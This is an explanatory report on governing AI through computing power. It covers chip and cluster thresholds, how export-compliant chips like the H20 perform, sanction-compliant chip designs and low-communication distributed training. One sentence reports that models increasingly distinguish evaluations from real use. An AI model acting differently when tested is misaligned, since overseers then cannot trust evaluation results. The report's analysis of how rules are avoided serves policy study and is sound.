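# Choosing what to measure when governing computing power, and how activity moves outside the rules

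## What rules on computing power measure

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that developers need to build and run it. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. Every such rule needs a numerical threshold, such as the speed of a chip, the size of a cluster or the length of a training run. The threshold may be a poor guide to what the government cares about, and once it becomes law, companies have a reason to rearrange their products and purchases around it.

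Compute appeals to regulators because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. Chips are physical, and according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), this means that large installations are easy to detect, a seller can refuse a buyer, outsiders can count the hardware, and only a few firms make it.

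### Training a model on many chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. During training, a computer feeds the network examples and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. The longest phase, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses. Running the finished model, called inference, also needs computing power.

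No single chip could do this work in a reasonable time, so engineers divide it among many. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the layout. Each node has eight chips joined by a fast link called NVLink, and a network called InfiniBand connects the nodes. DeepSeek's engineers split the model into 16 successive stages, spread its specialised sub-networks over eight nodes, and had different groups of chips process different portions of the data. Chips that share a task must constantly exchange intermediate results, and they do no useful work while waiting for data.

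A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform each second, written FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Chips are usually faster with shorter numbers, so the US export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which combines speed with the length of the numbers.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that move between the processor and its memory each second. It matters a great deal when a model generates text, because each new word requires a lot of reading from memory and relatively little arithmetic. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's account of its own hardware, that memory access becomes the main bottleneck at that stage. Most data-centre AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor.

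Interconnect bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip exchanges with other chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate how it affects the speed of V3 when the model runs across many chips. One round of exchange takes about 121 microseconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, and under 7 microseconds at 900 gigabytes per second. If communication were always the limiting factor, the faster link would raise the maximum speed from 67 tokens (word fragments) per second to about 1,200. The higher figure is theoretical, but this difference is why a regulator might want to limit the link as well as the processor. For example, Nvidia cut the H800's chip-to-chip link from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US rules.

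A cluster is a set of chips that work as one system. Sastry and colleagues include sets whose chips are far apart, although developers normally keep them in one data centre to reduce communication overhead. A cluster's size is the number of its chips or, more usefully, their combined speed.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Unlike the other quantities, it describes a piece of work rather than equipment. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one A100 chip running at peak speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chips for a week or about 1,000 chips for a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time because chips seldom sustain their peak speed.

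### Why regulators use a proxy

A government that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons would ideally measure a model's ability to help with them. But there is no model to test before training, and the tests available afterwards are still weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from actual use.

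Operations are easier to estimate in advance, because developers plan expensive runs in detail. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that a developer can be reasonably sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. A regulator could have an estimate of the operations at that point, though it would know little about what the model will do.

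Training compute serves as a proxy for risk, meaning a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with its capabilities, which in turn correlate with risk. None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend using it because regulators cannot get more direct measures, such as capability tests and risk estimates, cheaply or early enough to decide which models to examine.

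### Four places to draw the line

A rule can apply to the chip itself. US export controls, for example, use performance limits to determine which products need a licence. An official can check a chip's specifications before it leaves the country, whatever the buyer intends to do with it.

A rule can also apply to a computing cluster. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a US executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster running at that speed, equivalent to roughly 320,000 A100s at peak, could perform 10^25 operations in 28 hours. A cluster one hundredth as large would not have had to be reported, but could perform the same number in about four months. A cluster threshold therefore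 measures how quickly somebody could train a large model, not whether anybody is doing so. Heim and Koessler similarly note that the threshold concerns the possession of infrastructure, which can be used to run models as well as to train them.

The EU's AI Act measures the compute used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the hardware used or how long training took. The threshold doesn't count compute used to run the model after training, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such thresholds, finds none that attaches a duty to that compute.

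Lastly, a rule can apply to an organisation because of the kind of organisation it is, as bank regulation traditionally has. In AI, such rules could apply to large developers and the cloud companies that rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of their customers' use of compute and help verify it.

### Denying access and choosing whom to supervise

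Export controls are meant to keep a rival from training the most capable models, or at least to slow it down. The EU threshold is meant to select a small number of models for closer inspection. Heim and Koessler call this an "initial filter", after which evaluations of the model itself should decide what safety measures the developer has to take. They also propose that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter its consequences should be. Refusing a sale is a heavy consequence, so by this reasoning denying sales requires a better proxy than selecting models for inspection does.

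The aims also fail in different ways. A filter can miss a model and still do its job if the regulator has another way to cover it. In the EU, for example, the Commission's AI Office can classify a model as posing systemic risk even when it falls below the threshold. Denial fails if the rival can assemble the same capability from whatever remains on sale, so it depends on the combined power of all the uncovered chips, which a limit on each chip does not cap.

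A proxy that suits one aim may thus be nearly useless for the other. Training compute works for selection because a cooperative developer can report it, but it does not help a customs officer, who has only the chips to inspect and no training run. The officer can look up a chip's speed, but a domestic supervisor learns little from it, because the same chip could be used to train a frontier model or to answer customer queries.

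### Five tests for a proxy

Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful features, among them that it tracks risk, that outsiders can verify it and that developers cannot easily circumvent it. Features of this sort can be recast as questions that apply equally to chips and clusters:

1. Does the quantity track the target? *Beyond Training* gives a reason for doubt about training totals. A capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The figures are an illustration and not a measurement, but the mechanism is real.
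2. Can an outsider verify it? Cloud companies have billing records that show which chips a customer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers calculate training compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the size of the model and its data, so that a discrepancy would stand out. Practice lags well behind. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers or cloud companies reported themselves.
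3. What does it cost to change the number without losing useful performance? If algorithms stay fixed, a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model, and Heim and Koessler count this as a strength. A developer could lower a benchmark score at almost no cost. Still, *Beyond Training* cites four techniques for getting frontier capability out of a run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute at inference.
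4. Does it stay valid over time? By Heim and Koessler's count, the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. A line near the frontier when lawmakers draft it can sit well behind the frontier by the time it applies.
5. Whom does it cover by mistake? Erben and colleagues judged that 10^25 operations would take in too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended 10^26. On Heim and Koessler's rather optimistic rental prices, the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and ten times that for 10^26, so the higher line would also spare smaller companies.

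How much each test matters depends on the rule's aim. If the aim is denial, the third test probably matters most, because the people the rule targets are trying to get around it. A supervisor who mainly wants information can tolerate some evasion, but needs reliable figures and a list short enough to act on.

### The boundary problem and misspecified rules

In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart argues that effective regulation puts those inside it at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves to the unregulated side. The policy researchers Toner and Fist have a similar worry about AI. They think heavy requirements on big clusters of leading chips might lead companies to train on scattered or less advanced hardware, which would be much harder to regulate.

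Some of this movement is legal and some is not. Suppose a country caps mortgages at 90% of a home's value. A buyer can get around the cap legally by taking out a second mortgage or borrowing from a bank abroad, which is called avoidance, or illegally by forging the valuation, which is called evasion. More inspectors will catch more forgeries, but dealing with lawful second mortgages requires changing the rule itself. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* describes one such change. Several European countries let a lender repossess a home only on a first mortgage in the national register. Second and foreign mortgages remain possible, but they are in effect unsecured, so few lenders want them.

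A rule can also fail because its proxy was wrong, or has become wrong. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. An imperfect proxy can still be useful. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it may well work better than an instruction to "drive safely", which drivers and police would interpret differently. A rule is misspecified when the mismatch between its proxy and its purpose defeats that purpose. A rule can be overinclusive, covering conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, or underinclusive, leaving out conduct that it should have covered.

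The article's historical cases show two routes to this result. The first is avoidance of a badly chosen term. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never "in orbit" under the treaty. The second is a bad forecast. In the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress wrote royalty rules for digital tape recorders, which it expected to become a household item, and exempted recordings on computer hard drives. Early MP3 players copied music from hard drives, a court held that the act did not cover them, and the act was obsolete within six years.

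The article argues that compute thresholds are likely to cover unremarkable models as computing gets cheaper and to miss capable ones as algorithms improve. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. The article recommends that lawmakers state a threshold's purpose in the law and review the number often, though it concedes that agencies tend to treat the reviews they must already do as a formality.

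## Chip speed, memory and connections: which one limits training

Whether a limit on chips targets the right quantity depends first on what slows a chip down: its arithmetic, its memory, or its connections to other chips. US export controls have mostly limited arithmetic speed. That is the right quantity to limit for pre-training, or close to it, but largely the wrong one for generating text. Newer training methods involve a lot of text generation.

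### How the export rules measure speed

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, an MIT study of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip), give the US formula for total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and neural network computation consists mostly of these steps. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' speeds in FLOP/s already include it, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the rule uses whichever gives the highest TPP.

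Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, its leading chip of 2022, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That speed assumes "sparse" data, in which at least two numbers in every group of four are zero and the chip can skip them. The export rule counts only the speed on dense data, which is half that, about 990 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to fit the export limits, peaks at 148 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2,370.

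The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the H100 then performs 1,979 trillion dense operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, which leaves the product of the two unchanged. A manufacturer therefore can't usually alter a chip's rating by quoting its speed for shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, is an exception, because it performs 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers but 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 36,000 or 56,000. The higher figure counts under the rule, whether or not the buyer can train usefully with 4-bit numbers.

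The EU's threshold for training compute does not adjust for bit length. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach 10^25 operations in about half the time on the same chips, though each operation is less precise.

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled, and its density is about 2.9. A density limit is meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small, efficient chips.

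Del Sozzo and colleagues describe two tiers of controls. The stricter tier applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The second tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 falls just below the second tier. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays outside both tiers only if its die is larger than about 750 square millimetres, because a smaller die would raise its density to 3.2 or more.

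TPP is also a theoretical maximum. Nvidia calculates its peak speeds at a "boost" clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the other assumptions behind such figures: good cooling, operations that never depend on each other's results, and data that is always already in the processor. Somala's *Ban the H20*, an essay arguing for tighter controls on that chip, says GPUs typically achieve 30–50% of their peak speed during training and only about 10% when they generate text.

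### The slowest resource sets the pace

Engineers explain the difference between peak and achieved speed with the "roofline" model. A task needs a certain number of arithmetic operations, and it also has to move a certain number of bytes. If the chip can calculate and move data at the same time, then the slower of the two determines how long the task takes:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

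The name comes from the graph of this relationship, in which bandwidth forms the sloping part of the roof and peak speed the flat part. Memory limits a task when the chip performs few operations on each byte it fetches, and the processor limits it when the chip performs many.

Consider pre-training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is

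C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that each parameter contributes to the model's prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. For this model the total is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, and finish in about 17 days. A thousand H20s at the same utilisation take about 115 days, nearly seven times as long.

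The H20's faster memory doesn't help much here because training processes many tokens together, and the chip can use each parameter it fetches for every token in the batch. Arithmetic takes longer than fetching once a parameter is used for about 295 tokens on an H100, but only 37 on an H20. The H20 is therefore easier to keep busy and might achieve more than 40% of its peak. This can't make up for its slower processor, since even at 100% utilisation, which no real system reaches, the H20s would need 46 days.

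When the finished model generates text for a single user, it produces one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so this takes about 21 milliseconds. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second and takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds on the H100 and about 0.5 on the H20, so reading memory takes up nearly all the time on both chips. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster, even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. Somala likewise reports that the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100.

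| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit dense (trillion FLOP/s) | 990 | 148 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 2,370 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Pre-training on 1,000 chips, 40% utilisation | 17 days | 115 days |
| Generating one token for a single user | 21 ms | 17.5 ms |

The H20's lead over the H100 depends on serving few users at once. A company can generate text for many users together, reading the parameters once for all of them, much as in training. If the parameters were the only data to read, the H100 would overtake the H20 at about 44 simultaneous texts, and with several hundred it would be almost seven times as fast.

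The chip must also read the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for every earlier token of a text. The cache grows with the length of the text, and users can't share it as they share the parameters. Somala points out that for long texts it can take up more memory than the model itself, which limits how many texts a chip can process together. In the example, the parameters leave 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 26 on an H20, so an H20 has room for 2.6 times as much cache. This gives the H20 an advantage with long texts, which are mostly what reasoning models and AI agents produce.

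Software can also change the bottleneck. DeepSeek's engineers found a way to compress the cache by more than 90%, and Somala writes that this makes generating short and medium-length texts depend more on arithmetic again. A regulator trying to limit text generation would have trouble choosing a single quantity, because the bottleneck depends on the length of the texts, the number of users and the design of the model.

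For pre-training, speed per chip is a good guide to how long a given number of chips will take, but it doesn't limit the number of chips. About 6,700 H20s would match the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia produced over a million H20s in 2024, which at equal utilisation would match roughly 150,000 H100s. Substituting slower chips costs money, however. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a dollar buys about five times as much TPP when spent on the B300 as on the H20. The buyer also has to connect and power the larger number of chips.

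### When links between chips are the bottleneck

The roofline model extends to the links between chips, which can be a third bottleneck. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each passing 8,192 numbers per token to the next, and eight H100s in one server share the work of each layer. The chips must combine their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. With 16-bit numbers, each chip sends about 9 megabytes for every token of training text.

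At peak speed, each chip's share of the arithmetic takes about 53 microseconds per token. Sending 9 megabytes takes about 20 microseconds over the H100's NVLink connection, which carries 900 gigabytes per second in both directions together. At 400 gigabytes per second, the limit of the export-compliant H800, it takes about 46 microseconds. Over the H100's standard PCIe connection, at 128 gigabytes per second, it takes 143 microseconds, so the link is clearly the bottleneck.

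On these figures, the H800 would still spend slightly less time exchanging data than calculating. If the chips had to stop calculating while they exchanged data, each token would take about a third longer than on an H100, a handicap but a much smaller one than the H20's. The first US rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a link limit of 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the link and leaving the processor almost unchanged.

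Developers can also divide the work so that each server holds a few whole layers instead of a slice of every layer, which means the chips exchange much less data. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek made up for the H800's slower links by changing how it divided the model and the data. Other researchers have trained models across distant sites with far slower connections. A limit on links therefore mainly adds engineering work, while a limit on arithmetic means developers must train for longer or use more chips, and better software only partly makes up for that.

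A slow link also matters less when the chip is slow. A chip with the H20's peak speed would need about 355 microseconds for the arithmetic in this example, and even the PCIe connection could move the data in that time. Adding a link limit to a strict speed limit would therefore do little more to hinder pre-training.

### Reinforcement learning brings memory into training

Training and text generation have become less separate as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, has spread. Usually, a language model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training system adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The model has to generate each answer token by token before it can learn from that answer.

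For the 70-billion-parameter model, an attempt of 10,000 tokens, generated alone, takes about 209 seconds on an H100 and 175 on an H20. Learning from the attempt takes 4.2 × 10^15 operations, which at 40% utilisation is 11 seconds on an H100 and 71 on an H20. Together, the two steps take 220 seconds on an H100 and 246 on an H20. This makes the H20 only about 12% slower here, compared with nearly seven times slower in pre-training.

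This is an extreme case. Developers generate many attempts together, so each reading of the parameters serves all of them, which restores much of the H100's advantage. With 32 attempts at once and enough memory for their caches, the H20 would again be more than four times slower over the whole cycle. But attempts are often long, and their caches fill the memory, which limits how many fit on a chip. The real figure probably lies between these cases and varies between training runs.

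Somala describes another way that generated text feeds training. Reasoning models write examples, developers train a new base model on them, and the better base model becomes a better reasoning model. AI agents also need to generate text continuously while they act and learn. A country with plenty of memory bandwidth but little arithmetic capacity could generate this text well, but it would have to find the arithmetic capacity for pre-training elsewhere or start from a model that someone else has published.

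Export controls aimed at pre-training therefore leave out a growing part of training. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300's TPP is 23.6 times that of the H20. Its memory bandwidth is only twice as high, at 8 terabytes per second compared with 4. Neither ratio alone shows how much the two chips differ in usefulness for training a current model.

### Searching for the best legal chip

Nvidia's H20 is one chip, and a designer who set out to get the best performance the rules allow might do better. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025), a Princeton study, tested this systematically. It identified which parts of a chip's architecture are restricted by the US limits on TPP, bandwidth and performance density, then searched the range of compliant designs for those that run large language models fastest. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large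 Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, had already introduced LLMCompass, a tool that estimates how a chip would perform when running a model, even if nobody has manufactured it.

Ning and Wentzlaff measured the two phases of inference separately. In the first, prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. It has all the tokens from the start and can process them together, so this phase is heavy in arithmetic. In the second, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time and depends on memory. The best compliant designs were 4% faster at prefill and 27% faster at decoding than a chip that the rules restrict.

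The roofline model predicts this pattern. The rules cap arithmetic but leave designers much freer to improve memory, and better memory helps decoding most. It is more surprising that a legal chip could match a restricted one at prefill. The restricted chip was probably not far above the limits, so the 4% doesn't show how legal chips compare with the best chips on sale in the United States.

Ning and Wentzlaff also examined how well a chip's legal rating predicts its performance. Designs with the same peak speed can differ widely in how fast they run a language model, as the H100's and H20's memories suggest. When they combined peak speed with suitable limits on the architecture, the distribution of predicted performance became 42.4 times narrower in the best case, though other combinations did less well. A rule that combines the measures can therefore target performance much more precisely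 and interfere less with other products.

They propose that regulators use such features to replace a distinction in the current rules, which treat some chips differently depending on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed them for data centres. Because marketing is easy to change, a rule could instead exempt any chip with a specified architecture that suits video games but is inherently poor at AI.

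These results all concern inference and don't directly apply to training, where large batches shift the bottleneck back towards arithmetic and the links between chips matter more. They are relevant to the text-generation part of reinforcement learning, but Ning and Wentzlaff did not measure how much a compliant design would speed up a complete training run.

In the talk *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, Ning (2025) argued that the existing limits also make chips more expensive to produce. The density limit is one likely reason. A manufacturer can meet it without losing speed by enlarging the die with silicon that has no other benefit to the customer, but larger dies contain more defects on average, and fewer of them fit on each wafer.

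### Adding memory to the rule

In January 2026, the US government added memory bandwidth to one of its rules on selling chips to China. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the usual kind of memory outside the processor. A chip must be below both limits to qualify, so a manufacturer can't compensate for a slow processor with unlimited memory bandwidth.

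The definition of memory bandwidth is written to prevent some forms of avoidance. It covers high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor and cheaper graphics memory mounted separately. Bandwidth to DRAM by any other route also counts, unless it is already included in the chip's interconnect bandwidth. Before export, an independent American laboratory must confirm each product's speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, and may do so by testing a sample. Memory bandwidth can therefore be verified about as well as TPP. The two limits are still loose enough to allow Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, making it at least as good for pre-training and considerably better at generating text.

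However, the definition covers only DRAM, and some AI chips use little or none. They keep a model's parameters in SRAM (static random-access memory), which is faster and sits on the processor itself. The Language Processing Unit (LPU), which Groq developed, works this way. Nvidia describes the LPU's high on-chip memory bandwidth as especially important for decoding, when users want each token quickly. Such a chip scores zero on a measure of HBM or DRAM bandwidth, even though its memory is faster than any GPU's.

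Cerebras takes the idea further by making one chip out of an entire silicon wafer. According to *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), a survey of hardware for running language models, the company's WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer, and is 57 times larger than the largest GPU. The survey reports that a system using the earlier WSE-2 generated 2,700 tokens per second with a model of 8 billion parameters. Even with 8-bit parameters, an H100 would have to read 8 gigabytes per token, which limits it to about 420 tokens per second for a single user. A wafer is far larger and more expensive than a GPU, but the comparison shows how much performance a DRAM measure can leave out.

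These chips have limited memory capacity. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and would not fit on one WSE-3. Groq's first chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so the model would need about 300 of them, and the links between them would matter a great deal. Training needs several times more memory than inference because it must also store adjustments to the parameters and intermediate results. The gap in the definition therefore matters more for text generation than for pre-training.

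A speed limit would still apply to both designs. Cerebras's wafer has far more arithmetic capacity than any GPU. The survey lists Groq's first chip as 25 by 29 millimetres, with a speed of more than one trillion operations per second per square millimetre. If those are 8-bit operations, the chip's TPP is at least 5,800 and its density at least 8, above the strictest limits in the general export rules. But its TPP is far below 21,000, so the chip would meet both limits for case-by-case review without a design change. To close this gap, regulators could also count SRAM bandwidth. Ordinary GPUs contain fast SRAM too, but only tens of megabytes, so the measure would probably need a minimum capacity to separate the two kinds of chip.

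Memory speed can matter more for one chip than for another, even when both use DRAM. *DFModel* (2024) compares 80 hypothetical systems that combine existing processors, memories and links. On a language model with a trillion parameters, GPUs and Google's similar chips made 1.66 times better use of their processors with HBM than with ordinary, slower memory. "Dataflow" chips did equally well with either. A GPU runs a model one operation at a time and returns intermediate results to memory, while a dataflow chip passes them directly from one operation to the next. A limit on memory bandwidth would therefore hold back a GPU but barely affect a dataflow chip. A strict enough limit would give designers a reason to move to architectures that need less bandwidth.

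### Fixed limits and faster chips

Arithmetic speed has also improved faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years with 32-bit numbers. Memory size doubled every 3.29 years and memory bandwidth every 3.41 years.

A threshold set at the level of today's chips would therefore become outdated much faster if it measured speed rather than bandwidth. On these trends, chips would reach about 11 times a 16-bit speed limit after five years, but less than 3 times a bandwidth limit. The record since 2020 fits the speed estimate quite well. Nvidia's A100, released that year, has a TPP of about 5,000, just above the current limit of 4,800, and the B300 of 2025 has eleven times as much. Part of that increase comes from the B300's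 unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, and without it the factor is about seven.

The trends may not continue. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication in 2017. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold, a one-time gain. The figures are also peak values, so they don't show how much of the extra speed a developer could use. That share may well be falling, because the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth grew by about a third each year. As this ratio rises, a chip has to process larger batches to use its full speed, and the added speed is of little use for work that can't be batched.

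Whether an aging threshold is a problem depends on its purpose. A government that wants to deny a rival the best chips may welcome a fixed speed limit, because the gap between the best chip and the best legal chip grows without any new decision. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the 2025 limits held exports to a level of performance that Nvidia's own chips had passed in 2020. But ordinary products improve too, so a limit that applied only to the most powerful AI chips when officials wrote it comes to cover equipment that few people would regard as strategic, and demands for exceptions follow. A bandwidth limit would need fewer revisions, though a small error in setting it would matter for longer.

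Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer, were an early example. CSET examined over 900 AI chip products and found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full licence for export to China, while 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors may need an expedited one. Most of these products reached volume production only in 2024. CSET thinks the government probably never meant to control CPUs, because they aren't on its list of intended chip types. Some CPUs reached the licensing threshold because designers had added circuits for matrix multiplication, which let a CPU run AI models without sending the work to a separate chip.

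A CPU's rating also depends on choices that the rule leaves open. CPU makers rarely publish a figure for AI operations per second, so CSET estimated it by multiplying each core's operations per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock rate. Suppose a processor has 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its TPP is about 1,990 at a base clock rate of 1.9 gigahertz, which is below the 2,400 threshold, and about 3,040 at a boost rate of 2.9 gigahertz, which is above it. At the boost rate, its TPP would also be higher than the H20's, but few buyers would choose it over an H20 to train or run a large model, because ordinary server memory supplies only a fraction of the H20's bandwidth.

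Chipmakers could easily satisfy such a limit. CSET expects that American companies would disable the matrix circuits and sell the rest of the processor in China, much as Intel disabled a similar feature in its 2021 desktop chips for other reasons. It also warns that Chinese customers might switch to domestic CPUs for fear of losing access to American ones. But exempt CPUs can still run finished models, which frees up scarce AI chips for training.

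A memory test would avoid most of these mistaken restrictions, because CPUs seldom use HBM. But powerful CPUs without HBM also don't trigger an existing check, which requires chip factories to investigate a customer's design further if it contains both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, since it may be a prohibited AI chip. CSET recommends that the government give factories a separate warning sign for CPUs and tell companies how to calculate a CPU's speed.

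## Experiments in training over slow connections

Rules that measure the links between chips or the size of a cluster assume that a large training run needs many chips in one place with fast connections. Several teams have tried to train language models on distant groups of chips instead. They found that the links between groups can be slow, although in nearly all the experiments the chips within each group still had fast links. The largest such run over the internet used about a thousandth as many operations as the largest known run in a data centre.

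### Why ordinary training needs constant communication

The simplest way to spread training over several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. From its part, it calculates a gradient, which describes how every parameter should change. The sites average their gradients and all make the same update, which keeps their copies identical. They can't start the next batch until they have done this, and a large run goes through hundreds of thousands of batches.

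If the thousand H100s training the earlier model with 70 billion parameters were split equally between two sites, they would do the arithmetic for a batch of 4 million tokens in about 4 seconds. The gradient takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and a connection of 5 gigabits per second would take 224 seconds to carry it, so the chips would be idle 98% of the time. Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way at 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

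### Letting groups of chips work alone

An older method, local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting parameters), lets each site make many updates to its own copy before the sites average their results. Google DeepMind researchers adapted it to language models in 2023 and called their version DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". One round works as follows:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same parameters.
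2. Each group trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. H is often between 30 and 100, and some experiments went up to 500.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones, and the groups average these differences.
4. The system treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the starting parameters. It adds momentum, which means that the direction of earlier rounds partly carries over. Every group then receives the result.

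In symbols, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where M is the number of groups and θ_m stands for the parameters of group m after its H steps.

If H is 100, the two sites in the example work for about 420 seconds and then wait 224, so the chips are busy 65% of the time. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts the wait to 56 seconds and keeps the chips busy 88% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, a later variant, can remove most of the remaining wait by sending the parameters one fragment at a time while training continues.

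The groups still have to keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken group delays the rest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the merged version. A group that fails can rejoin later with slightly outdated parameters.

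None of these methods is mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and their average may be worse than a model trained with constant communication.

### How much quality the models lose

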